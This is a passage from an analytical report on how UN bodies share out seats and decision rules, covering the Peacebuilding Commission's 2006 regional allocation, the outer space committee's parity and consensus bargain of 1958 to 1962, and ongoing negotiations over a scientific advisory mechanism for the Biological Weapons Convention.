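The seven compensating seats corrected most of the imbalance among the four groups outside the West. Latin America and the Caribbean went from one seat to four, about one short of its proportional share. Africa ended up about two seats short, while Asia and Eastern Europe were each short by less than one seat.

Compensating seats could not undo the Western group's lead, because they only add members. The group received none of the seven compensating seats but still finished with nine seats on the Commission, roughly twice its proportional share. For nine seats to match the group's share of UN membership, the Commission would have needed about 60 members, and therefore 36 compensating seats.

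The Assembly also guaranteed each group at least three seats in the Committee as a whole, according to the summary of the UN General Assembly's *Election of 7 members of the Organizational Committee of the Peacebuilding Commission* (2006). Meeting this minimum took three of the seven new seats, two for Latin America and the Caribbean and one for Eastern Europe. The groups had to bargain over only the other four, of which Africa took two and Asia and Latin America one each.

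The Assembly has enough seats to guarantee each regional group at least three members on the Commission. The permanent members of the Security Council and the one seat ECOSOC gives each group always provide at least four Western members, two Asian, two Eastern European, one African and one Latin American. Even if all the remaining seats in the other four membership categories went to the West, the Assembly would need only six of its seven seats to bring every group up to three. The guarantee would be less secure if ECOSOC stopped giving each group a seat.

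Several other terms made the result easier to accept by making it temporary. ECOSOC assigned its two spare seats to Africa and Asia only "for the purpose of the first election" and did not say who would have them next. The United Nations' *Economic and Social Council Decides on Distribution of Seats* (2006) reports that, before the decision, Colombia said its group understood the seats would rotate so that underrepresented regions could take part. The resolution does not promise rotation, but the group could cite Colombia's statement at the next election, and other states could let it pass without agreeing to it.

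ECOSOC also allowed states in the same regional group to share a two-year term if it approved the arrangement, so two governments that wanted the same seat could each hold it for part of the term. The two groups of contributors also planned some rotation among their members. Sharing gives more states a turn but does not increase a group's total number of seats, so it could ease rivalries within the Latin American group without resolving the group's complaint.

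The Assembly's own split applied only to that year. The Assembly agreed to review the distribution annually, taking account of changes in the other categories. On 16 May Eliasson reminded members that the election would "not set a precedent" for how the regional groups shared seats in future. Such a disclaimer lowers the stakes, though a group that had done well could still cite the numbers and would have good reason to. The annual review gave the disclaimer some force because it guaranteed a chance to ask for a different split.

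The review could have an effect only if some seats fell vacant, so the Assembly staggered the terms of its seven members. Two, from different regional groups, would serve one year at first, and the other five would serve two. Yearly elections would then alternate between two seats and five. Eliasson also defended staggering as a way to keep some experienced members in place each year. But in a year with only two vacancies, the Assembly might not have enough seats to restore the floor for every group that had fallen below it.

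### Filling the seats

Once governments had divided the seats among the regions, they chose the states quickly. ECOSOC set its election for 12 May and chose Angola, Belgium, Brazil, Guinea-Bissau, Indonesia, Poland and Sri Lanka. On 16 May the Assembly filled its seven seats in a single meeting.

The Latin American and Caribbean group had endorsed exactly three candidates for its three seats, and the Assembly accepted Chile, El Salvador and Jamaica without a ballot. The other groups had more candidates than seats, so 190 states voted by secret ballot:

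- For the two African seats, Egypt won 158 votes, Burundi 139 and Libya 70. Burundi was the only one of the three with the African group's endorsement.
- For the Asian seat, Fiji beat the Philippines by 108 votes to 79.
- For the Eastern European seat, Croatia beat Bosnia and Herzegovina by 119 votes to 64.

All four winners reached the required majority in the first round. Egypt's result suggests that a group's endorsement matters much less in a real contest.

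The Assembly had asked members to consider both regional balance and experience of recovering from conflict. These aims can conflict, because a region owed three seats may not have three states with that experience that want them. In this election, regional balance came first. Burundi, Croatia and El Salvador had all come out of wars since 1990, but Chile and Jamaica had not.

Eliasson then drew lots to decide which two of the seven winners would serve one-year terms. He turned a domino box upside down to show that it was empty before tiles with the seven names went in. He drew Jamaica and Croatia. The draw spared the groups another negotiation over who should accept the shorter term, and nobody could blame the outcome on a rival.

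But the two groups were not equally likely to keep their seats. Eastern Europe would have dropped to two seats without Croatia's, below the guaranteed minimum of three, so the minimum more or less reserved that seat for the group at the next election. Latin America and the Caribbean, the group that had complained most about its share, would still have had three seats without Jamaica's, so other regions could more easily claim that seat a year later.

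The Commission first met on 23 June 2006, 174 days after the summit's deadline and 185 days after the founding resolutions. The seat decisions came on 8 May, 139 days after the resolutions. The elections took another eight days, and the first meeting came 38 days after the last election. Governments did not bargain continuously through those 139 days, but Eliasson told the Assembly that they had discussed regional representation "at length" and that the decision was "long overdue".

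### Disputes that moved into the rules of procedure

In a letter of 18 May 2006, Eliasson said he was confident that the Committee would agree on its structure, rules and working methods at its first meeting or soon after. According to Security Council Report, members adopted only a short set of provisional rules and put off the questions that divided them.

Members disagreed again about regional balance when the Committee chose its officers. Angola became chair for a year. Some members wanted four vice-chairs, one from each of the other regions, while others proposed two. The Committee elected Norway and El Salvador as vice-chairs and put off deciding the final number until it knew how many countries it would advise. The Asian and Eastern European groups, which held 11 seats between them, had no officer for the time being.

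Donors' influence was another issue. The founding resolutions invite the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and other institutional donors to every meeting. Members expected these institutions to take a full part in discussions about particular countries, but only states would be able to block consensus.

Much of the rest of the discussion concerned the meetings on individual countries, where most members expected the Commission to do its main work. Some wanted the Organizational Committee to approve the results of these meetings, which would have made seats on the Committee more valuable and given governments a chance to reopen texts already agreed. By June, opinion was moving against the idea. Members also disagreed about how often the Committee should meet, whether it should hold debates on general themes, and how civil society groups could contribute.

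These arguments continued the dispute over seats. The May agreement had settled who would sit on the Committee, but not how much influence donors should have. A government that felt outnumbered by donors could no longer change the membership, but it could still press for stricter rules. Security Council Report links the arguments to developing countries' fear that the UN was giving less weight to regional representation and more to the Security Council.

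### What the compromise cost

The seven compensating seats enlarged the Committee from 24 members to 31. All 31 can attend the meetings on individual countries, along with the country concerned, its neighbors, major contributors, UN officials and financial institutions. Security Council Report expected the size of these meetings to become a key issue, because they had to include everyone with a stake and still allow a real discussion. It also expected the consensus rule to make the Commission less effective. Under that rule, the added seats let seven more governments block a decision.

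Security Council Report made these judgments as the Commission opened, so they are forecasts of the drawbacks, not measurements. The effect of the seat bargain would be hard to separate from other influences in any case. Security Council Report also expected the Commission's success to depend heavily on how the chair ran its business and whether its support office had enough resources, neither of which the seat formula determined.

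A more predictable drawback of the annual review was that the regional groups would return to the division of seats every year, when two or five of the Assembly's seats came up for election. The founders had made the first agreement easier by promising to revisit the division, although each later round would involve far fewer seats.

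## Keeping rival powers in: the UN outer space committee

The Latin American governments took their seats on the Peacebuilding Commission even though they disliked their share. The Soviet Union, by contrast, did not take its seat on a UN outer space committee in 1959, when it and the United States were the only countries launching satellites. The UN did not have a working committee that included both powers until March 1962, after two enlargements and an understanding about voting.

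### The demand for parity

In 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union both asked the General Assembly to discuss space. The Soviet Union tied the subject to disarmament and wanted to ban military uses of space and close foreign military bases. The United States wanted to discuss only scientific cooperation. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* (1958) instructed the US delegation to the UN to keep the two subjects apart.

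On 18 November the Soviet delegation gave way and submitted a new draft, which dropped weapons and bases and proposed that 11 states plan a permanent space committee, according to the United Nations' *Question of the Peaceful Use of Outer Space* (1958). Four of the 11 were socialist and three belonged to NATO. Argentina had a defense pact with the United States, so each bloc could count on roughly four seats. The other three states were India, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (then a union of Egypt and Syria).

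The United States and 19 other states proposed an ad hoc committee to study outer space and report within a year. Of the 18 members they named, only the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Poland were socialist. Twelve were the United States and countries tied to it or its allies by defense pacts, which was enough to pass any proposal if they voted together.

The Soviet Union demanded parity between the two blocs, which would have let the socialist states at least tie a vote. Washington refused. In a second telegram that November, the State Department told the delegation to hold a "firm line" against parity and to expect a serious fight in the Assembly. The department saw the Soviet draft as an attempt to take the lead on space, and wanted the United States to keep control of the subject. It was more flexible about the committee's tasks, so the sponsors added three Soviet suggestions to their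 text, on continuing joint research, exchanging information and coordinating national programs.

The proposal went to the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament and security. On 24 November the committee approved the list of 18 by 51 votes to 9, with 21 abstentions. All nine opponents belonged to the Soviet bloc, while India and the United Arab Republic abstained. Those two countries and Burma had proposed that the committee ask the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on an approach first. The United States and 24 others voted this down, and its three sponsors abstained. The Soviet delegate said he had offered his draft as a basis for a unanimous decision and would not put it to a vote.

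In December, with British diplomats looking for a compromise, the State Department authorized its delegation to accept, as a fallback, Romania, Austria and one more Western European state as members, or only the first two, or Romania alone. The Soviet Union would first have to give an assurance that it would participate meaningfully. Moscow also wanted Australia dropped, but the delegation was not to agree to this. Adding Romania alone was the most generous option for the socialist states, and it would have given them only four of 19 seats. The department doubted that any such offer would work because it thought the Soviet Union would accept nothing less than parity, but a year later the Soviet Union accepted seven seats out of 24.

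### Thirteen members without the Soviet Union

According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, the Soviet Union called the ad hoc committee "one-sided and heavily weighted in favor of the Western powers", and the three socialist members boycotted it. India and the United Arab Republic joined the boycott because they thought the committee could do nothing useful without the Soviet Union. This left 13 of the 18 members, and only Sweden among them was outside the Western alliances. The committee could still meet, but it could no longer claim to represent both sides or the countries between them.

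The 13 finished their report in ten weeks. According to URSI (1959), the international union of radio scientists, they first met on 6 May 1959 and asked the Secretary-General for a survey of what international bodies were already doing in space. He enlisted experts from the International Council of Scientific Unions to help. The members set up a technical and a legal committee, each of which wrote a report, and the full committee issued its own on 14 July.

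Argentina later cited that report's view that only an international agreement could settle where air space ends and outer space begins. Spain cited its suggestion that the UN Secretariat coordinate cooperation, and found support in it for the principle that all states were free to explore space, since no country had objected to satellites passing overhead. Even in this friendly group, Argentina insisted on removing a comparison between space and "other regions of the Earth", in case it weakened territorial claims in Antarctica, according to *The United Nations Ad Hoc Committee* (1959), a note in an international law journal.

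The committee produced advice despite the boycott, and some of it lasted. The principle of free exploration went into a resolution that the whole Assembly adopted in 1961. But the 13 participating members could not arrange cooperation with a space program whose government was absent.

The boycott also improved the Soviet Union's terms. In December 1958 Washington was willing to add one socialist state, and by December 1959 it had agreed to four.

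### Seven socialist seats and two idle years

The Assembly created a permanent Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space on 12 December 1959. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (1959) records that the two powers and ten other states sponsored the draft. All 18 members of the old committee kept their places, and the Assembly added Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Austria and Lebanon. This gave the socialist states seven of 24 seats (29%), up from three of 18 (17%).

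This was well short of parity, which enlargement alone could not have achieved. Only nine UN members had voted with the Soviet bloc in 1958, so even if all nine had joined, they would have faced 12 Western states and allies. Parity would have required some Western members to leave, and the United States had refused to give up even Australia.

Members were to serve for 1960 and 1961. The committee first met on 27 November 1961, almost two years after the Assembly created it and 34 days before those terms ended. It elected officers and issued a report the same day, which Italy's delegate called "purely formal". By then the Soviet Union had put the first human in orbit. The United States had gone ahead with a project to scatter 350 million tiny copper wires in space, over astronomers' protests, and the UN had no working committee to discuss it.

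### Officers, voting and composition

The members managed to agree on officers at the November meeting. Franz Matsch of neutral Austria became chairman, with a Romanian vice-chairman and a Brazilian rapporteur, so each bloc had a post but neither had the chair. India's delegate later praised Matsch as someone who "could secure universal acceptance", which suggests that he was chosen mainly because both powers could accept him.

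Voting rules were harder to settle. The Soviet Union had criticized the outer space committee's procedure in a letter to the Acting Secretary-General, and the First Committee took up the dispute in December. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1211th Meeting* (1961) records Australia's reply on 5 December that the Assembly's rules already applied to its subsidiary bodies, and that the outer space committee should not start with a veto that might never be needed. But Australia and other Western delegations were willing for the chairman to state that members would aim to agree without voting. Two days later Byelorussia, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, accused the United States of wanting an "obedient majority" that could impose decisions on the Soviet Union, and called for the committee to work by "equality and unanimity".

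Other governments took positions between the two:

- India proposed that the committee never vote. The chairman would sum up any consensus, and where there was none, the committee would report the differences to the Assembly, which alone could take final decisions. Formal unanimity, India warned, would give every member a veto.
- Greece objected that a unanimity rule would make one state count for more than all the others together. It accepted, though, that decisions on important matters could not be carried out unless all states complied.
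- Iran thought any formal change in the voting procedure would be a step back toward the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor.
- Spain saw no reason to change the rules, but hoped for practical reasons that members would not need to use them.

The United Nations' *First Committee, 1213th Meeting* (1961) contains all four of these arguments. They show that little practical difference remained, since almost everyone wanted agreement without votes and the dispute was over whether to guarantee it.

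The socialist states also reopened the question of composition. On 5 December, Australia responded to an earlier Soviet objection by saying that the Soviet Union had accepted the membership in advance and that military alliances were irrelevant to a committee on peaceful uses. Australia was willing to add two African states because many African countries had since joined the UN. Later in the same meeting, Poland said the committee had to represent the "three groups of States" that made up the world, meaning the Western, socialist and neutral countries. The Soviet Union's conduct at this stage looked suspicious under the test for a pretext, since it had accepted its seats and then raised further objections, but its later participation counts against that reading.

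### The settlement

On 7 December India told the First Committee that the main powers were negotiating an agreed text, and asked it to postpone the debate until the 11th. On the 11th, all 24 members of the space committee jointly submitted a revised draft.

The original draft had proposed Chad and Nigeria as new members. The revised draft, in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1961), included Ghana, but a United Nations correction dated the same day changed the list to Chad, Mongolia, Morocco and Sierra Leone. Governments were evidently still negotiating the list as the text went to print. The draft also required the committee to meet by 31 March 1962. The Assembly adopted it unanimously on 20 December, explaining in the United Nations' *Resolution Adopted by the General Assembly* (1961) that the four additions reflected the growth in UN membership.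 The committee now had 28 members, eight of them socialist.

The committee met again on 19 March 1962, twelve days ahead of the deadline. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Second Meeting* (1962) shows that Matsch announced an understanding on voting, reached in informal consultations. It would be "the aim of all members" to conduct the work so that the committee could "reach agreement in its work without need for voting". He asked for objections, heard none and declared the matter decided. The understanding also covered the subcommittees.

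The wording almost matches the formula Australia had described on 5 December. It states an aim without changing the rules of procedure, so members kept the right to ask for a vote. The United States therefore avoided a formal veto, and the Soviet Union got a practice that worked much like one as long as everyone respected it.

The committee began operating at this point, more than 27 months after the Assembly had created it. It invited the UN's weather, telecommunications and science agencies to attend as observers, along with an international committee of space scientists. On 29 March it set up two subcommittees, one for scientific and technical questions and one for legal ones. It gave every member a seat on both, which spared it another fight over composition.

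### Seats, voting or better relations?

The American delegate said the December resolution, which enlarged the committee and gave it new tasks, had broken "two years of dangerous stalemate". The Soviet delegate, by contrast, welcomed a "more representative" membership and the decision to work by agreement, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Third Meeting* (1962).

The table shows how the enlargements changed the balance of votes. Albania appears as socialist throughout, although it had fallen out with Moscow by late 1961.

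| | Ad hoc committee, 1958 | Permanent committee, 1959 | After enlargement, 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and countries tied to it or its allies by defense pacts | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Socialist states | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Other states | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 24 | 28 |
| Socialist share | 17% | 29% | 29% |
| Votes that defeat a proposal if everyone votes | 9 | 12 | 14 |

The second enlargement left the socialist share unchanged but weakened the Western position. In 1958 the socialist and other states together had six votes, three too few to defeat a Western proposal. In 1959 they had exactly the 12 they needed, so a single defection would have let the proposal through. After 1961 they had 16 and needed only 14. In practice, governments did not divide so neatly into blocs, and several of the "other" states often sided with Washington. Still, the three African seats probably did more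 than Mongolia's to protect the Soviet Union from being outvoted.

Seats alone cannot explain why work began in 1962, because the Soviet Union had more than doubled its bloc's seats in 1959 and the committee then sat idle for two years. The voting formula may not have been enough alone either, since Western delegations were already offering it in early December 1961 while the argument over composition continued. But the Soviet side may simply have been holding out for formal unanimity before settling for less. The extra seats and the voting formula came too close together to tell for certain whether the deal needed both.

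A general improvement in relations is a weaker explanation for the deal itself. Governments reached it only four months after the Berlin Wall went up, during one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Khrushchev and Kennedy exchanged messages about pooling efforts in space in February 1962, after the Assembly had voted. Those messages may well have helped the March meeting go smoothly. American and Soviet scientists also began direct talks on joint projects in March. *The Partnership*, a history of the Apollo–Soyuz mission, reports that the American negotiator, Hugh Dryden, found the first conversations "generally free of cold-war propaganda".

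Bad relations could still have prolonged the stall. In 1960, the committee's first year, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. In *Outer Space*, a telegram from later in the 1960s, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations reported that the Soviet Union would not conclude a space agreement then under discussion. The Mission said it could not tell how much this was due to unrelated quarrels such as Vietnam.

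### Did agreement without voting replace parity?

Parity and consensus both protect a bloc that mainly fears being outvoted. A bloc with half the seats can defeat any proposal by tying the vote, but under consensus it needs only one seat to block a proposal. A state that gets a consensus rule therefore has much less reason to care how many allies it has on the committee.

The socialist states themselves linked procedure to membership. Poland told the First Committee in December 1961 that the Soviet proposals on procedure had been meant to reduce "the disproportion in the existing membership". The Soviet Union wanted a voting rule to make up for missing seats, and it got a softer version of that rule in the statement of March 1962.

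Later enlargements better test whether the Soviet Union still cared mainly about its share of seats. If it did, it should have objected as that share fell. The Space Studies Institute lists the states that joined when the committee grew to 37 members in 1973 and 47 in 1977. East Germany was the only new member from the Soviet bloc. Leaving out Albania, the bloc then held eight of 47 seats, or 17%. It stayed in the committee, although the same share had led it to boycott the ad hoc committee in 1958.

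The Soviet Union's acceptance of a small share of the seats is good evidence that consensus had replaced parity, but the committee's changing membership may also explain it. By the 1970s many more developing countries sat on the committee, and they did not reliably vote with the United States. The Soviet Union had less to fear from a vote than in 1958, so it might have accepted a small share even without the understanding on consensus.

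Consensus also did not provide everything that parity would have. Equal numbers would have given the socialist states more voices in debate and a public acknowledgment that the two blocs ranked equally. The Soviet Union settled for the right to block unwelcome decisions, which did not help it get its own proposals adopted. This protection was probably the most valuable part of its demand and the easiest for the other side to grant.

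### What the bargain cost later

Enlargement settled disputes because it gave seats to new states without taking any from old ones, but for the same reason it had no obvious stopping point. The committee now has 104 members, according to *Members of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025) from UNOOSA, the UN's space office. That is more than half of all UN member states, making it one of the largest UN committees. Because the committee's practice is to decide by consensus, the number of governments that can hold up a decision has risen from 28 to 104.

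New members also brought new interests. By 1977 the committee included the equatorial countries Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya. A group of equatorial states was then claiming special rights over the orbit above the equator where a satellite stays over one spot on the ground. States that wanted free use of that orbit now had to seek agreement with countries that had a direct interest in restricting it.

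The negotiations on a moon treaty show how consensus can slow a committee down. According to the State Department's *Telegram 3110 From the Mission to the United Nations*, the committee adopted its report unanimously in June 1975 after a two-week session. But no delegation had changed its position on the treaty since the legal subcommittee last met, and the members could agree only to commend two draft articles on the moon's natural resources as a possible basis for compromise.

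The decision rule cannot fairly be blamed for all of this. Governments disagreed about who should profit from lunar resources, and a majority vote would not have made the losing side sign a treaty. Consensus was slow but productive between 1962 and 1979, when the committee used it to negotiate all five of the UN's space treaties. Since then, the committee's membership has grown, but what governments want from space law has also changed, so the membership figures alone do not show that size caused the lack of new treaties.

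Consensus did not remove the threat of a walkout either. In the mid-1980s the Heritage Foundation's *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space*, an advocacy paper from a conservative American think tank, reported that officials in Washington were considering leaving the committee. One complaint was that the committee had taken up disarmament, which the United States had worked to keep out in 1958. Under consensus, the United States could block recommendations it opposed but could not stop other members from discussing subjects it disliked.

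## Choosing scientists: open membership or a selected few

The outer space committee gave every member a seat on both of its subcommittees, which avoided another fight over composition. The founders of a scientific body can similarly admit one expert from every country. The body then has to work with whomever governments send and may be too large to write a report. A small committee is easier to run and can be more expert, but someone has to choose its members.

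The member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, have been considering a scientific advisory body for at least a decade. IAP, a network of science academies, listed a proposal for one among the papers governments had submitted by 2016 (IAP, 2016). As of October 2026, the convention still has no such body, although governments have provisionally agreed on most of its design.

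### Who nominates, screens and appoints

Governments usually nominate the candidates for an international expert body. This gives governments a stake in the body, but it excludes scientists whose governments dislike or overlook them. An open call, like the one the UN used for its AI panel, lets more scientists be considered. It also produces a long list of candidates, and whoever shortens that list has much of the power over the membership.

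An organization with a strong head can let that person make the final choice. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) appoints the 25 members of its Scientific Advisory Board from governments' nominees. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no comparable official, only a small support unit in the UN's disarmament office. Its member states would have to appoint a committee themselves, and they work by consensus.

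Whoever appoints the members has to weigh regional balance against expertise. The two conflict most when a region puts forward few candidates or when its candidates all work in the same field. A fixed quota sets each region's share of seats in advance but risks leaving a gap in expertise. A looser requirement, such as "due regard to geographical balance", leaves more room to choose the best candidates but doesn't guarantee any region a seat.

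Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field like biological weapons, because many of the people who know most about it work for companies or defense laboratories. Excluding them would deprive the body of much of its expertise. Usually, experts instead disclose their interests and step aside from particular topics, so someone must receive the disclosures and decide what to do about them.

### What governments and scientists control in the climate and biodiversity panels

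The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) divides these powers between governments and scientists. Governments meet in a plenary that decides which reports to commission, approves their outlines and the budget, and elects a bureau of 34 scientists. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, but bureau members choose among the nominees. The authors then write the chapters and respond to comments from outside experts and governments. When the plenary approves the summary, authors attend to check that any new wording matches the chapters.

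The biodiversity panel, IPBES, which governments founded in 2012, works in much the same way. Its plenary also elects a panel of 25 experts, five from each UN regional group, to oversee the scientific work. These experts select each assessment's authors, of whom no more than a fifth may be nominated by bodies other than governments. Giving every regional group the same number of seats is simple, but the groups differ in size. Eastern Europe gets as many seats as Africa, which has more than twice as many states.

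In both panels, governments bargain over regional representation mainly when they elect a small supervising group, and scientists then assemble the author teams. Governments can probably accept this because they control the outline at the start and the summary at the end. When a body's experts publish without government approval, governments can influence its reports mainly through the choice of members, so they have more reason to fight over that choice.

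### Three models for advice on biological weapons

At the end of 2022, the BWC's Ninth Review Conference decided to develop a mechanism to assess scientific developments and advise member states. Review conferences take place about every five years and make the convention's main decisions. The Ninth left the mechanism's design to a working group open to all member states. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a text by the group's chair, the conference gave the group 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, told it to work by consensus and urged it to finish "preferably before the end of 2025".

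In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Revill (2023) set out three options: limited participation, open-ended participation and a hybrid. The table compares them, with the hybrid's sizes taken from the October 2025 draft.

| Model | Who takes part | Size | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
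| Open-ended | Experts from every member state that wants to send one | Up to nearly 190, at one per state | Agreeing on membership | Writing a focused report |
| Limited | A selected committee | 25 on the OPCW's board, the nearest existing example | Writing a focused report | Agreeing on membership |
| Hybrid | An open group, a selected committee and temporary groups on single topics | One expert per state in the open group, 25 on the committee, up to 15 in each temporary group | Giving every state a part while a few people draft | Deciding how much power each part has |

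Negotiators settled on the hybrid. In the draft, an open Review Group first discusses each topic and produces a broad review. A small Reporting Committee then takes that review into account and writes findings and recommendations.

Science academies had already tried out the two-stage design. IAP (2024) describes an online meeting in November 2023, open to a wide range of experts, that was meant to narrow the questions. A smaller group of 38 participants from 32 countries then took these up in Trieste. The trial tested how the two stages would work together, but not the hardest part of the design, which was getting governments to agree on a list of members. The organizers invited the participants themselves, and even the smaller group was about 50% larger than the proposed committee.

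Outside advice has mostly been about how the experts should work. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommended flexibility in choosing topics, and advice based on input that experts offer unprompted. A body that can raise topics itself is more useful for early warning, but the choice of experts also matters more, since they would no longer just answer governments' questions.

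### Filling the Reporting Committee

Under the October 2025 draft, governments would nominate candidates for the Reporting Committee and the Review Conference would appoint 25 of them after consultations. Fewer than one member state in seven could have a national on the committee at any time. Members would serve in a personal capacity and could come from universities, biological companies and military organizations, among other places. The selection criteria include a record of publications or professional work, a spread of scientific fields, equitable geographical distribution and gender balance, but no regional quota.

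The draft was inconsistent about where candidates would come from. Under its main decision, committee members would come from the Review Group, in which each state has one expert, but under its terms of reference, each state could propose "one or more experts" directly to the Review Conference. Choosing only from the Review Group would prevent any state from holding two seats on the committee. Direct proposals would give more choice but favor countries with many scientists to offer.

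In February 2026, delegations agreed that the committee should have "up to 25" members, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by the independent analyst Richard Guthrie. This wording lets the committee start work with empty seats if governments cannot agree on every name.

A new way of appointing members also gained support that week. The chair of the advisory mechanism would consult governments and draw up a list from their nominations, and the Review Conference would adopt the list as a package. Under consensus, a government that strongly objects to one name can hold up all 25 appointments.

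Guthrie pointed out that the proposal was circular. The chair would need to prepare the list before the Review Conference, but there would be no chair until the mechanism existed, which only the conference could create. He thought there was a strong case for a one-off arrangement for the first appointments. If the committee has to come from the Review Group, governments also need to set up that group early.

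Delegates also asked what would happen if the Review Conference could not agree on the members. Review Conferences are normally five years apart, so the committee could stay empty until the next one. When the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a work program, it passed the task to the annual meeting of member states, which adopted one in 2017. Some governments now oppose giving the annual meeting such powers, which makes it harder to write the same fallback into the new mechanism.

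Replacing a member who leaves raised the question of whom the experts represent. One option was to let the member's government name a successor, and the other was to let the mechanism's chair choose. Many delegations preferred the chair, because letting a government fill the seat would suggest that the seat belonged to it. In August they agreed that member states would meet informally to choose the successor, which avoids the cost of a formal meeting. Governments still make the choice under this arrangement, but no single government controls the seat.

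### Who objected to what

The working group held its latest session in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. An automatic transcript of one meeting, the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, clearly shows which governments took which side, although it is unofficial and contains obvious errors.

**Regional and gender balance.** The draft contained competing phrases in square brackets. Niger wanted the text to say "reflecting equitable geographical representation" because the existing wording, "with due reflection of", was only a promise to try. Algeria, Panama, South Africa, Thailand and others supported Niger. Most of those who spoke about gender wanted the phrase "gender balance", while Iran preferred "equal opportunities" for men and women. The United States opposed all of this language. When the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, asked whether it could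 join the consensus, it said no without giving a reason.

Pakistan, which was leading small-group talks on the mechanism, brought a compromise to the closing meeting on 21 August. Spain objected that it weakened the reference to gender, and Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo also defended balance. According to the United Nations transcript, Uganda's delegate said his country had many disease outbreaks and he would be shocked if experts discussed them without anyone from countries like his. His argument is about expertise as well as fairness, because scientists who have worked on outbreaks know things that a committee chosen by publication record might miss.

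The wording of the terms of reference may matter less than it seems. If the Review Conference adopts the list of members by consensus, an African government can reject a list with too few Africans, and the United States can reject one that it thinks puts balance ahead of merit, regardless of the terms of reference. The wording would mainly affect the first list proposed and which side has to justify an objection.

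**Conflicts of interest.** The August draft said that each expert "should" submit a statement of any activity that could affect their impartiality, or appear to. Russia opposed the paragraph, arguing that the government nominating an expert was responsible for checking for conflicts and that unfounded accusations could be used to block the experts' work. Cuba said that nobody could verify the statements and that other paragraphs already covered independence. India suggested making disclosure voluntary, citing concerns about politicization under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

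France, Germany, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States all favored some form of disclosure. Canada said that disclosure statements were routine in science and not meant as punishment. France proposed that experts submit them before their appointment, and Peru wanted them updated throughout the term. Panama opposed making them voluntary. In response to the worry about abuse, Poland said that the OPCW's board had similar rules and that Poland had not seen any government use them to attack a member. Neither India nor Poland described a specific case, so their remarks do not show how often such rules are misused.

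Meyer kept asking what would happen if an expert lied, and wondered whether the others should blame the expert or the nominating government. The October 2025 draft had partly addressed this by allowing the mechanism's chair to ask a member to step aside from a topic, and to suspend or dismiss one who broke the code of conduct. Germany said that delegations had since deleted language on consequences. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the membership of anyone who submitted a false or incomplete statement.

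Delegations had long agreed that the experts would serve in a personal capacity, but this debate showed that they disagreed about what this meant. Russia treated a government's nomination as the guarantee of an expert's integrity. France wanted scientists to be able to disagree with their own governments, and feared that the committee would otherwise repeat the national positions heard in diplomatic meetings.

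**Control over reports.** In the October 2025 draft, the Reporting Committee reported to member states every year. In August, Russia and Cuba had wanted its reports to go to the Review Conference instead of the annual meeting of member states, and Iran had wanted the committee's work to go through the Review Group first. The United Kingdom objected that saving up five annual reports would defeat the purpose of advice on emerging science. Germany, Panama, Singapore and South Korea also wanted yearly reporting.

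The next day, delegations agreed that the Review Group would report to member states each year and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The compromise gave annual reports to the governments that wanted timely advice and gave Iran something close to the route it wanted. It also gave the open group more power over the small committee's work. A government with no expert on the committee therefore has less reason to mind, since it can still have one in the group that passes on the results.

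Some governments wanted the experts to adopt reports by consensus. Many of these governments accepted that a report could set out divergent views, and the October 2025 draft required both the Review Group and the Reporting Committee to include minority opinions. At discussions that UNIDIR described in September 2026, speakers from other advisory bodies said that openly recording dissent was often more useful than seeking agreement. The remaining dispute is over whether the words "by consensus" should appear throughout the mechanism's rules, including those on how governments appoint its members and officers.

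The table gives the position at the end of the August session.

| Question | Position |
|---|---|
| Overall design | Hybrid agreed |
| Size of the Reporting Committee | Up to 25, agreed |
| Status of experts | Personal capacity, agreed |
| Replacement of members | Informal meeting of member states, agreed |
| Reporting | Annual reports through the Review Group and a five-year compilation, agreed |
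| Choice of chair and vice-chairs | Mostly agreed, with two phrases open |
| Regional and gender balance | Open: the United States opposes any reference, while many others insist on one |
| Conflict-of-interest statements | No agreement reported |
| The words "by consensus" | Open, and set aside for later |

"Agreed" here means provisionally agreed. Governments can go back on any paragraph if they do not adopt the whole report, and Meyer told them he was sure some would reopen agreed text in December.

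### How much of the delay is about composition

The working group missed the deadline it had been urged to meet. It had agreed on only about half of the draft when its December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events (2025). The share that delegations had accepted, at least informally, rose to 75% in February 2026 and 93.5% in August. These figures measure the amount of text, and the paragraphs still open are the ones governments found hardest.

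If delegations had settled every question about the experts in August, they still could not have adopted the report. It also covers verification, exchanges of information to build confidence, national laws and a second mechanism to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. Several of these disputes are much older than the proposed committee:

- Some importing countries want to be able to challenge trade restrictions on biological equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what they sell.
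- Governments disagree about whether all verification measures should be legally binding.
- The United States objected to letting donors other than member states pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.
- Some governments want the annual meeting of member states to take decisions between review conferences, and others want to keep all such powers for the conferences themselves.

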